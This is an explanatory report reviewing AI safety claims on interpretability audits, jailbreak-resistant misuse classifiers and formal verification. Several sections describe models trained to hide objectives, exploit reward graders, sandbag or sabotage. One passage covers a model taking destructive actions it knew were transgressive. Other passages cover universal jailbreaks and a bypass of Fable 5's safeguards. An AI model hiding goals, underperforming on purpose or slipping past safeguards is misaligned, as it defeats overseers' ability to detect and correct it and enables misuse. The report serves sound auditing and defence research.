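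Nanda hedged his forecast, saying that he was "not that confident" about the limits of future research and could not predict what large numbers of AI researchers might discover. He still wanted companies to use interpretability as one of several imperfect defences.

The two essays conflict less than their titles suggest. Nanda wrote about systems far smarter than people and suggested that high reliability might mean a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe. Amodei's goal for 2027 was to detect most problems. A tool that consistently caught 70% of them would meet Amodei's goal but fall far short of Nanda's standard.

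Nanda (2025) later explained, in December's *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, that his team was moving away from complete reverse engineering towards narrower tasks with measurable results. His example was Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness (a model's ability to recognise a test), in which simple steering had worked better than more complex methods. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, he called himself "a big convert to probes". The interviewer, Robert Wiblin, summarised Nanda as thinking that the field's most ambitious vision was "probably dead".

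*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* criticises this pragmatism, arguing that if the field judges every project against easier methods that use only a model's outputs, it will drop work that produces understanding but no immediate gain. The essay also criticises newer tools that translate activations into sentences, because the sentences can include content that was never in the activations.

### The auditing game of 2025

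Researchers can measure how well an audit works only if they already know what it should find. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic therefore trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and then trained it to conceal this. Four teams who did not know the objective investigated the model, and three of them found it (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). According to Amodei, some of the teams used interpretability tools productively.

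The game showed that auditors could uncover a concealed goal, but with only four teams and one model, it couldn't show how often they would do so or how much the internal evidence contributed. Human teams can't play again once they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) avoided this problem by giving the same model to AI agents, which can start over as often as needed.

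A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts. It tended to stick to an early guess. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data were key to success. However, Anthropic had developed the agents on this game, so they might do worse on a model they were not designed around.

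### AuditBench

In February 2026, Sheshadri and colleagues released a much broader test. They trained each copy of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests or a habit of making up citations about AI safety. They planted each behaviour with either example conversations or documents describing it, then trained the models not to confess by one of two methods. This made 56 models (14 × 2 × 2).

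An auditing agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could chat with the model in every investigation. At the end of each one it made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any of them was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Audits that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with many generated prompts | 58.0% |
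| Writing the user's next message, with many generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Putting opening words in the model's mouth, with many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools used only the model's outputs. They work by taking the model out of its assistant role, in which it has learned to keep its secret. One model, for example, gave Anthropic's researchers only praise. When one of these tools made it write users' messages, it wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then checked how the model treated such users.

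Tools that read or altered activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models. On models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered it by almost four percentage points. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall but sometimes helped. In one group of audits, they raised the agent's success at finding a bias against AI regulation from 1 in 16 attempts to 8 in 16, while two of the output-only tools raised it to 15 in 16.

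The agent caused part of the trouble by making poor use of good evidence. In a model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder revealed a feature about the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. Steering models towards honesty did harm because they admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on those faults.

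These results conflict with Anthropic's finding that interpretability tools were key to winning the earlier game. The most likely explanation is that a tool's value depends heavily on how researchers planted the flaw. The earlier game used one model and one training recipe, and Sheshadri and colleagues warn that such a test can create false confidence. A more capable agent might benefit more from the internal tools. But flaws planted by brief extra training may leave unusually clear traces, so a naturally occurring flaw could be harder to find than any of the 56.

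### False alarms and models that hide their abilities

AuditBench allowed the agent ten guesses and never tested whether it could recognize a model with no hidden behavior. The UK AI Security Institute and its partners included normal models in a test of "sandbagging", in which a model hides what it can do. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, two of which deliberately did worse on some tests. A second team had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbagging models, using conversations, prompts and probes.

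The auditors judged one of the five models correctly. They caught one sandbagger, missed the other and accused all three innocent models. Probes did better than methods based on outputs and correctly pointed to deception in one sandbagger, but they also gave false alarms, and the auditors found it hard to know when to trust them.

The auditors then had another 80 hours in which they could also train the models. They got two of the five right, still worse than guessing. Training on a single correct example restored the full performance of both sandbagging models, but it sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging too, which made it less useful for detecting sandbagging than for removing it. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers use it without first proving that a model is sandbagging.

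Anthropic had more success with models that did not try to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage work at the company and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated agent held about 2,100 test conversations with each model, and a human auditor read the most suspicious ones. The auditor classified all five models correctly in under two hours, without using any evidence from inside the models. The agent's summaries and scores alone exposed only one saboteur, because averaging over thousands of conversations obscured the clearest examples.

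Behavioural audits that need few resources can therefore catch open sabotage. Evidence from inside the model is supposed to be most useful when the model conceals its behaviour, but the results so far are weakest in those cases.

### Internal evidence in system cards

Anthropic publishes a "system card", a report on safety tests, with each major model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, dated 7 April, includes analyses of the model's internals. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary, Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. Its labelled features included "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing".

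Segerie's gun example also applies here. A feature labelled "strategic manipulation" might be active because the model is manipulating someone or because it is reading about manipulation. Anthropic partly addressed this by estimating which features affected what the model did next.

The June 2026 card for Mythos 5 shows what such analyses can add. In behavioural tests, the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Anthropic wrote that its interpretability analyses indicated the model was aware these actions were "transgressive" as it took them. If that is right, the model was not simply making mistakes, and the developer needs a different remedy. But the behavioural tests had already revealed the actions, so the analyses added evidence about a known flaw. Outsiders can't repeat the analyses because they don't have the weights.

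Auditors have also found traits that nobody planted. One of Anthropic's automated agents held hundreds of conversations with Claude 4 models and found that they tended to drift into what the company called a "spiritual bliss" state.

### Why a clean audit is weak evidence

Suppose that there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden flaw like those in AuditBench. If an audit would find such a flaw 58% of the time and finds nothing, the chance falls to

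(0.1 × 0.42) / (0.1 × 0.42 + 0.9) ≈ 4.5%

On the hardest group of AuditBench models, audits succeeded 22% of the time on average. At that rate, an audit that found nothing would lower the chance that a model has a hidden flaw only to about 8%. To lower it to one in a thousand, an audit would have to catch about 99% of such flaws. Nobody can measure the catch rate for flaws of an unknown kind, because there is no complete set of them to test on.

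In an interview quoted in *Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, Nanda said he no longer thought interpretability could guarantee that a model isn't deceptive, and that he didn't expect anything else to. A mathematical proof would give stronger assurance, but it requires a precise statement of what the model must never do.

### Scoring the interpretability claims

| Claim | Planted flaw | Unknown flaw | Added evidence | Certification |
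|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking at parts of a model could reveal deception (Nanda's early list) | Borne out for one concealed goal | Still open | Borne out | Not claimed |
| Auditing deception with interpretability is out of reach (Segerie, 2023) | Overtaken by events: the 2025 game | Still open | Overtaken by events | Borne out |
| Sparse autoencoders are unlikely to be a game-changer (Smith and colleagues, 2025) | Borne out on AuditBench | Still open | Borne out: one useful tool among several | Not claimed |
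| Interpretability can reliably detect most model problems by 2027 (Amodei, 2025) | Still open: not yet due | Still open: not yet due | Not claimed | Not claimed |
| Current research will not give highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence (Nanda, 2025) | Not claimed | Not claimed | Not claimed | Still open, but consistent with every test so far |

Segerie also claimed more broadly that whatever one wants to do with interpretability is probably better done without it. AuditBench's results support this for finding planted flaws. Google DeepMind's probe is evidence against it, since the probe detects harmful requests accurately and with little compute by reading activations. Segerie might not count that as interpretability, because a probe can detect a property without explaining how the model works.

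### What would count as meeting the 2027 goal

The goal is not yet due, whether "by 2027" means by 1 January 2027, as it literally does, or some time during that year, as people often intend. It includes an actor and a date, but doesn't define "reliably", "most" or "problems", or specify whether the model is trying to hide anything.

A fair test would use recent, capable models with many kinds of flaws, planted in different ways, including some models trained to conceal them. Auditors would have to find well over half of the flaws, get similar results when they repeated the audit, and rarely report flaws in sound models. They would also have to do clearly better than equally skilled auditors without access to the models' internals, because otherwise the success could not be credited to interpretability. No published result comes close to this, though AuditBench used a small auditing agent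 and public tools, and Anthropic may have better ones.

Tests with planted flaws can't fully settle Amodei's claim, because it was about the problems that models actually have. Anthropic could test that too by recording what its internal analyses found before it released a model, then counting a year later how many of the problems discovered since release were already on the list.

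## Blocking dangerous requests with classifiers

Even a model with no hidden flaws can help a user build a weapon if a jailbreak gets past its trained refusals. Since 2025, several companies have therefore added classifiers that screen requests and answers for misuse.

By December 2026 no company had shown that its safeguards were unbreakable. But on some of the best-defended models, experts needed hours instead of minutes to break the safeguards against biological weapons. Anthropic had also made its classifiers much cheaper to run and less disruptive for harmless users.

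### Why refusals were not enough

The most worrying jailbreaks are universal, meaning that one prompting method gets past the safeguards on the vast majority of dangerous questions in a field. Someone with a universal jailbreak effectively has a model without safeguards. Early models did little to resist even basic attacks. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find*, British government researchers got harmful answers from four models in 90–100% of cases when they tried the same attacks five times in a row.

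The history of image recognition suggested that this would be hard to fix. Researchers had found that tiny changes to a picture could make software mislabel it, and others kept breaking the proposed defences. Anthropic wrote in its 2025 blog post *Constitutional Classifiers* that researchers had described such attacks over ten years earlier, yet it knew of no fully robust deep-learning model in production. It was reasonable to conclude that robust protection was out of reach.

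### How a misuse classifier works

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the post, describes how Anthropic trains its classifiers. The developers first write a "constitution", a list of what the model may and may not help with. For example, it permits explaining high-school chemistry and forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals. A model without safety training then writes many requests and answers of both kinds. Software translates and rewords these examples, putting some in the style of known jailbreaks. The developers train the classifiers on the results and a large stock of harmless text.

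In the original design, one classifier reads the user's request and another reads the answer while the model is writing it. After each token, the second classifier estimates the probability p that the complete answer will be harmful. The software stops the answer as soon as

p > τ

where τ is a threshold that the developer chooses. If τ is 0.5 and the estimates after three tokens are 0.02, 0.10 and 0.63, the answer stops at the third. The classifier has to recognise harm early, because the software can't take back words that the user has already seen.

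Lowering a classifier's threshold for blocking stops more harmful answers but also more harmless ones. Larger classifiers make fewer mistakes but cost more to run. Because dangerous requests are rare, even a small error rate can mean that most blocked requests are harmless. If 10 requests in a million are dangerous and the classifier wrongly blocks 0.38% of the rest, it blocks about 3,800 harmless requests to catch at most 10 dangerous ones.

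### The first tests

Anthropic invited 405 people to red-team a prototype, or attack it to find its weaknesses. It offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that would make Claude answer all ten of its questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. About 183 people actively took part and spent more than 3,000 hours on it. None of their 113 reports described a jailbreak that produced all ten answers with even half the detail an unguarded model gives. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it impractical as a product.

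An improved version had much smaller drawbacks. It refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. It cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. Sharma and colleagues concluded that defending against universal jailbreaks while keeping a model practical to use was "tractable".

A 4.4% success rate is less reassuring against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 4.4% chance of succeeding, at least one of 50 attempts would succeed about 89% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, however. A company can also investigate a user who keeps setting off the classifiers, so the protection depends partly on monitoring.

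In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to spend a week trying to make a model guarded by classifiers answer eight questions about chemical weapons. No one got past all eight in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic counted 339 participants who had passed at least one question, estimated that they had spent 3,700 hours in total, and paid the four winners $55,000 in total. The contest was easier than a real attack because a grading program showed entrants whether an answer was detailed enough, and because Anthropic did not repair the classifiers during the week.

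The software developer Simon Willison had objected to the goal of the earlier test because he thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would also reveal worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues argued that a novice needs reliable help with many steps. Their most successful red-teamer got fully detailed answers to at most six of the ten questions. If building a weapon took ten steps and an attacker had a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each, the chance of getting all ten would be 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. This assumes that the steps are independent and that the attacker has no other source of help. A trained chemist might need only one or two answers, so Willison's objection is strongest for skilled attackers.

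### A cheaper successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported that further testing of the first design had turned up four universal jailbreaks, which took red-teamers an average of 27 hours each by their own account. Anthropic then built a classifier that reads the request and the answer together. Red-teamers found one universal jailbreak for that system, which took 100 hours, but the new classifier cost about 50% more to run.

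To cut computing costs, Anthropic split the work into two stages. A probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations, screens every conversation with very little extra computation. Only suspicious conversations go to a larger classifier, so some false alarms from the probe are acceptable. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the final system adds about 1% to computing costs and refuses 0.05% of harmless requests, or about 50 in 100,000. The earlier version refused 380 in 100,000, and the prototype refused 44,000.

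In 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, red-teamers found no universal jailbreak for the final system and only one "high-risk vulnerability", an attack that drew detailed enough answers to more than five of the eight test questions. The first design had 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The final system is therefore probably more robust, but the counts are too small to show by how much.

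The result also depends on who tests the system. Paid volunteers found no universal jailbreak for an intermediate version of the system either, but Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

Attacks that get past a classifier can also make the model's answers worse. Two attacks on the first design lowered Claude Opus 4's score on graduate-level science questions from 74% to 49% in one case and 32% in the other. Cunningham and colleagues worried about this difference because it suggests that attackers could find methods that degrade the answers less.

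### How long experts need

The best independent figures come from the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two models released six months apart. The institute's experts took 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the first model, and over 7 hours, roughly 40 times as long, to develop a new one for the second. The institute had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested.

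Progress has been uneven. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by the head of the institute's red team, contrasted the 5 hours needed to find a jailbreak for biological misuse with 10 minutes for other harmful requests. More capable models were not reliably harder to break, and capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. The institute attributes the gains mostly to the effort companies put into their defences. Its testers could still break well-defended products in 2026, and needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

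Hours of red-teaming are a useful measure, but tests count them differently. The 3,700 hours in Anthropic's public challenge include the time of 335 participants who got past at least one question but not all eight. The average of 27 hours covers only people who succeeded, and the institute's 7 hours were spent by specialists. These numbers therefore don't show that protection fell from 3,700 hours to 7.

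The hours also measure only the time to the first jailbreak. Once someone publishes it, the next attacker may need only minutes. Seven hours is little compared with the effort of making a weapon, so the delay is valuable mainly if the company uses it to notice the attack and repair the classifier.

### What "did prove feasible" covers

The classifiers are the deployment half of ASL-3, which Anthropic activated for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic's safeguards report that year also described vetting users who needed unfiltered access, paying for reports of universal jailbreaks, watching public forums and black markets for signs of them, and preparing rapid responses.

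When Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that ASL-3 "did prove feasible", it had good evidence that a company could build and run such safeguards. Refusals and computing costs had fallen to levels that few customers would notice. Google DeepMind and OpenAI had adopted broadly similar frameworks, and some companies had built classifiers against biological weapons.

The evidence about robustness was weaker. Most published tests used experts or experienced volunteers as attackers, not the attackers of modest means that ASL-3 mainly addresses. The UK AI Security Institute expects novices to need far longer than its own staff to break the safeguards, but it hasn't published a measurement. A week before Anthropic's statement, the institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If tools like this spread, an attacker may no longer need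 an expert's skill. The safeguards also protect only hosted models, not open-weight ones.

### Fable 5 and the dispute over a narrow bypass

In April 2026 Anthropic limited Mythos Preview, a much more capable model, to a small group of organisations because it considered existing safeguards insufficient. Less than three months later it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). Fable 5's classifiers pass requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, so users usually still get an answer.

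At the launch on 9 June, Anthropic wrote that completely preventing universal jailbreaks was probably impossible. It aimed to make them "sufficiently slow and costly" that it could stop them before anyone used them at scale. Outside testers had found no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours, although the UK institute had made progress towards one in a brief test.

Fable 5's restriction on cyberattacks "was bypassed within days", according to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026). Eduard Kovacs reported in SecurityWeek that Anthropic disputed a researcher's public claim to have jailbroken the model, saying that some of the examples came from other models and the rest contained only public information.

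Researchers at Amazon separately reported that they had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. On 12 June, the US government responded by barring foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. The company argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that recalling models over one narrow bypass would halt nearly all new releases in the industry.

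Anthropic's own tests support its view that this bypass did little harm. Several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tried could produce the same exploit. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also raises more false alarms in ordinary programming. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), government testers agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

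Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, because it judged that the unguarded model could significantly help someone develop a weapon. Researchers then rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, and retrained it. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, August 2026) reports that this cut the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85%. Patients can now ask about lab results, but the classifier still blocks virology, toxicology and molecular design, so most professional biologists can't use Fable 5 for their research. The low refusal rates of early 2026 applied to a narrower set of forbidden topics, so they don't carry over to Fable 5.

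After the suspension, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks from 0 to 4. The rating depends on how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easy it is to find. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores 0, so the same output can be serious one year and trivial a few years later as those tools improve. For the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported no evidence of a jailbreak in the most severe category, which is a much weaker claim than saying the safeguards can't be broken.

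### Scoring the classifier claims

The table scores each claim against the old standard, that nobody can break the safeguard, and the newer one, that breaking it takes an attacker more time and skill.

| Claim | Nobody can break it | Breaking it costs more |
|---|---|---|
| Robust protection is out of reach (the lesson drawn from image recognition) | Borne out so far: the UK institute broke every system it tested | True of a different question: a breakable safeguard can still slow attackers |
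| Defence against universal jailbreaks is tractable at a practical cost (Sharma and colleagues, 2025) | Refuted, if it means complete protection: the public challenge produced one within a week | Borne out for biological misuse on the best-defended models |
| ASL-3 "did prove feasible" (Anthropic, 2026) | Not claimed | Borne out for building and running the classifiers; still open for how long novices need |
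| Fable 5's restriction was bypassed within days (Schneier on Security, 2026) | Borne out by the Amazon report | True of a different question: by Anthropic's tests, the bypass gave attackers nothing new |
| Full robustness is probably impossible for any model (Anthropic, 2026) | Still open: consistent with the tests, but nobody has proved it | Not claimed |

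## Proving software correct by machine

Tests of a safeguard can miss an attack. Formal verification provides mathematical proofs that can rule out every failure of a stated kind in software, including failures that no tester has thought of.

For decades the main objection to proving software correct was that the proofs took experts years to write. By late 2026 AI models could write them in weeks for widely used software. But faster proof-writing hasn't resolved another objection to proving AI systems safe, which is that nobody can define "safe" precisely enough for the physical world.

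### A specification, a program and a proof

Suppose that a program has to find the largest number in a list of one or more numbers. The specification has two conditions:

- The result is at least as large as every number in the list.
- The result is in the list.

The program stores the first number and then reads the others one at a time. Whenever it reads a number larger than the stored one, it stores the new number instead. At the end, it returns the stored number.

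The proof relies on a loop invariant, a statement that stays true while the program repeats a step. Here the invariant is that the stored number is the largest of those read so far. This is true after the first number, because there is only one. If it is true after k numbers, it is also true after k + 1, because the program replaces the stored number if the next one is larger and otherwise keeps it. The program therefore returns the right answer for lists of every length, whereas tests could cover only some lists.

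Someone has to write this argument in a formal language such as Lean or Rocq before a computer can check it. A small program then checks each step against fixed rules of logic and rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow. Some tools also write part of the proof. In the programming language Dafny, people supply hints such as loop invariants and an automatic solver looks for the rest, as Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) explains.

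The checker can't verify that the specification is what people wanted. If the specification's author had forgotten the second condition, a program that always returned the largest number the computer can store would also pass.

### Twenty person-years for a small kernel

The usual benchmark for the effort of verifying software is seL4, an operating system kernel (the core program that controls what other programs may do). Researchers proved that its 8,700 lines of code do exactly what the specification requires for every input. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), this took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or about 23 lines of proof for each line of code. At that rate, an expert can verify about 435 lines of code a year.

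Few projects had the resources for this. Gavran (2026) recalls in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* that people long considered verification useful only in very niche cases, if at all.

### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

A group of 17 researchers, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposed a far more ambitious use of proofs in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024). Their proposed system has three components. A world model describes mathematically how an AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. Assuming the world model is right, a verifier proves that the AI meets the specification, or at least puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

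They argued that tests alone could not give enough assurance for very capable AI, and that their approach could plausibly provide it in a "satisfactory and feasible manner". They acknowledged that proofs were hard to produce even for fairly simple programs, but expected AI progress to make this substantially easier.

They also acknowledged that specifications get harder to write as AI systems become more general. A rule that a robot must not collide with anything is fairly easy to formalise, but a rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice is much harder. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about what counts as harm.

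To the objection that the world is too complex to model, Dalrymple and colleagues replied that a guarantee can allow for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, something proved about n steps holds in the real world with probability of at least

(1 − ε)^n

With an ε of 0.1%, a guarantee over 1,000 steps gives a probability of only about 37%, compared with 99.9% when ε is one in a million. A system that runs for a long time therefore needs an extremely accurate model.

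They also argued that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans must be able to predict the world well, so accurate models must be possible. This is a good reply to the claim that the world is unpredictable. But a dangerous AI needs only one plan to work, while a guarantee has to cover everything the AI might do. The AI's predictions may also be buried in a network that nobody can read.

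### What the critics objected to

Nora Ammann, one of the 17 authors, later answered the critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She considered the most substantive critiques to be an essay by Andrew Dickson and a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds.

Dickson argued that proofs apply to systems of symbols and rules, and that nobody has a complete set of rules for a human body or a society. He expected no strong guarantees about AI in the physical world in the near term, and at best some guarantees about rough approximations of that world. His example was the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had formally checked the design of its landing computer, but their proof didn't cover the landing. By one estimate he cited, computer and software faults made up about 20% of the risk of failure on Mars missions, so even perfect software would have left about 80%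 of the risk.

Both critics singled out an earlier proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro that machines for making DNA should have to prove that their products are safe. Dickson noted that one of the most advanced cell simulations of 2022 had covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes, while predicting what a new virus would do to a person could mean simulating trillions of cells for years. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds said the proposal would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". He also thought that a world model only moved the problem, since its authors would then have to convince everyone that it matched reality.

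Dickson overstated the advocates' claim when he described them as promising failure rates of zero, because Dalrymple and colleagues would accept a limit on the probability of failure. But such a limit also depends on a trustworthy world model, so correcting the overstatement doesn't answer his main objection.

Neither critic opposed proofs about ordinary software, and Dickson expected AI to help write them. In the comments on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, one reader called it "risible" to claim that anyone could specify and verify non-trivial safety properties. Another agreed that most of the plan was immature, but thought AI could do a lot to secure software.

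### AI learns to write proofs

When Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code was new, a researcher at the software company Galois was surprised by how well it wrote proofs. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reports that the agent completed many complex steps alone but still needed an expert as "project manager". Kleppmann (December 2025) forecast in *Prediction* that AI would make formal verification mainstream. He argued that a language model's hallucinations do little harm in proof writing, because the checker rejects every invalid proof and the model can try again.

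Machine-checked proofs then grew much longer. A landmark proof of the four-colour theorem in 2005 ran to about 60,000 lines, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes a proof of 13 million lines that Claude wrote largely on its own in 11 days. It is more than 200 times as long as the four-colour proof and includes proofs of 29,500 intermediate theorems.

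### The 123 libraries

In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a formal verification company, applied the same ability to existing software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs reuse.

The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project for fuzz testing, which feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs to see whether it crashes. In each fuzz test, the program is supposed to finish normally. Anthropic turned this expectation into a formal property of the compiled program, the instructions that the chip runs. Claude wrote a proof that the property holds for every possible input, and Rocq checked the proof.

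EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs covering 239 entry points, the places where a test passes data to a library. They show that for any input under 64 MB, the program exits without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Testing could never cover all of these inputs, because their number has more than 150 million digits. But the proofs assume a single-threaded program, a fixed amount of memory, a mathematical model of the Linux operating system and a RISC-V chip. They don't establish that the libraries have no other bugs.

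Claude had to repair some faulty code before it could prove that code correct. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed, including a security flaw in the widely used library libexpat. For code that Claude changed, the proof covers only the repaired version. Claude also failed to prove some targets, so the figure of 123 libraries isn't a success rate.

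Anthropic said the work took a few weeks. Claude's proofs ran to about 180 million lines, or 900 times as many as for seL4. The comparison overstates the progress, because the proofs about the libraries mostly show only that a library never crashes, which can be true even if it gives wrong answers. The seL4 proof covers everything the specification requires. In a separate part of the project, Claude came closer to that standard by proving that compression code in the Linux kernel follows its published format.

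Other groups soon published proofs for more common chips. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented one for the x86 type found in most PCs. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind went beyond crashes and proved security properties of the unmodified code behind the messaging app Signal, on the type of chip used in most phones. One property is that a thief who steals a user's current keys can't read earlier messages.

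These results help AI safety indirectly, since AI companies run their models on ordinary software, and RAND's design for secure data centres calls for verified components. But a proof that a server never crashes doesn't cover the output of the model running on it.

### Valid proofs of the wrong thing

Signal's proofs have about 6.5 million lines, which people don't need to read because Lean checks them. But the proofs depend on people trusting about 26,000 other lines, three times the length of seL4's code, that describe the chip and the properties to prove.

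Claude or another model can write these lines too, but no checker can confirm that they match what people meant. In an example from *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), researchers asked an AI model to formalise the deliberately false statement that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The correct value is 5 × 9 = 45. The model added the condition that x is a non-negative whole number. No such number satisfies 3^x = 5, and any conclusion follows logically from an impossible assumption, so the false statement became provable.

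Formal specifications written by AI are often valid in form but don't match what they are meant to describe. In one study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, 89.5% of an AI agent's formal statements were in valid form, but only 60.5% captured the original meaning. In another, leading models' specifications of real systems scored nearly 100% on form and about 46% on agreement with the actual code. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they have a reason to stress the need for experts, but others conducted the studies.

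People can test a specification by comparing it with a working system, if one exists. Anthropic's project also produced a verified program for running part of the Python language. To check whether it behaved like standard Python, the project ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both, and the results agreed in 99.95% of cases. This was possible because anyone can run standard Python, but there is no comparable system against which to test a specification such as "this AI will not harm anyone".

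That is why the objection about labour costs has weakened so much while the objection about specification has not. AI progress can make an expensive safety measure cheap, but it saves the most where a computer can recognise good work. A proof checker can reject a million bad proofs with little effort. Nobody has an equivalent check for a definition of harm, so writing definitions faster isn't enough to produce a trustworthy one.

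As a partial remedy, Keles (2026) proposes in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people stop calling software "formally verified" and instead state which properties they proved and what they had to trust. He notes that even seL4 and CompCert, a verified compiler, turned out to have bugs.

### Proofs about neural networks

A neural network is also a program, so in principle people can prove things about it. One property that researchers have verified is local robustness, which means that small changes to an input don't change the answer. For an image x and a classifier f,

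f(x′) = f(x) whenever ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

where x′ is the altered image and ε is the largest change allowed. An unsigned overview, *Formal Verification Limits for AI Systems*, puts the limit for such proofs at about a million neurons, and only in special cases. Hatfield-Dodds called even a model with a few billion parameters "wildly larger" than the tools could usefully handle. Treating its rounded numbers as exact would simplify the proof, but he warned that the conclusions would then be irrelevant to the real model.

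Large systems are hard to verify partly because the proofs take so much work, which AI might reduce. But a proof about a language model would also need a specification. Local robustness works as a specification for image classifiers because a slightly altered photo of a cat is still a photo of a cat. In a request to a language model, changing one word can make a harmless question dangerous, and the answer should then change too.

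In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that lets a customer verify which model answered a request. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times. Even with no overhead, a customer would learn only that the right model had answered, so a dangerous answer from that model would still pass verification.

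### Scoring the verification claims

| Claim | Ordinary software | A neural network's behaviour | "Safe" in the physical world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification takes too much labour for most software (the traditional view) | Overtaken by events: AI can write the proofs | Not claimed | Not claimed |
| AI could make proofs substantially easier (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) | Borne out | Still open | Still open |
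| Guarantees relative to a world model are feasible (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) | Still open | Still open | Still open |
| Model weights are intractable to verify (Hatfield-Dodds) | Not claimed | Borne out so far for large models | Not claimed |
| Strong guarantees about AI in the physical world are out of reach in the near term (Dickson, 2024) | Not claimed | Not claimed | Borne out so far |
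| AI will make verification mainstream (Kleppmann, 2025) | Borne out on cost; still open on everyday use | Not claimed | Not claimed |

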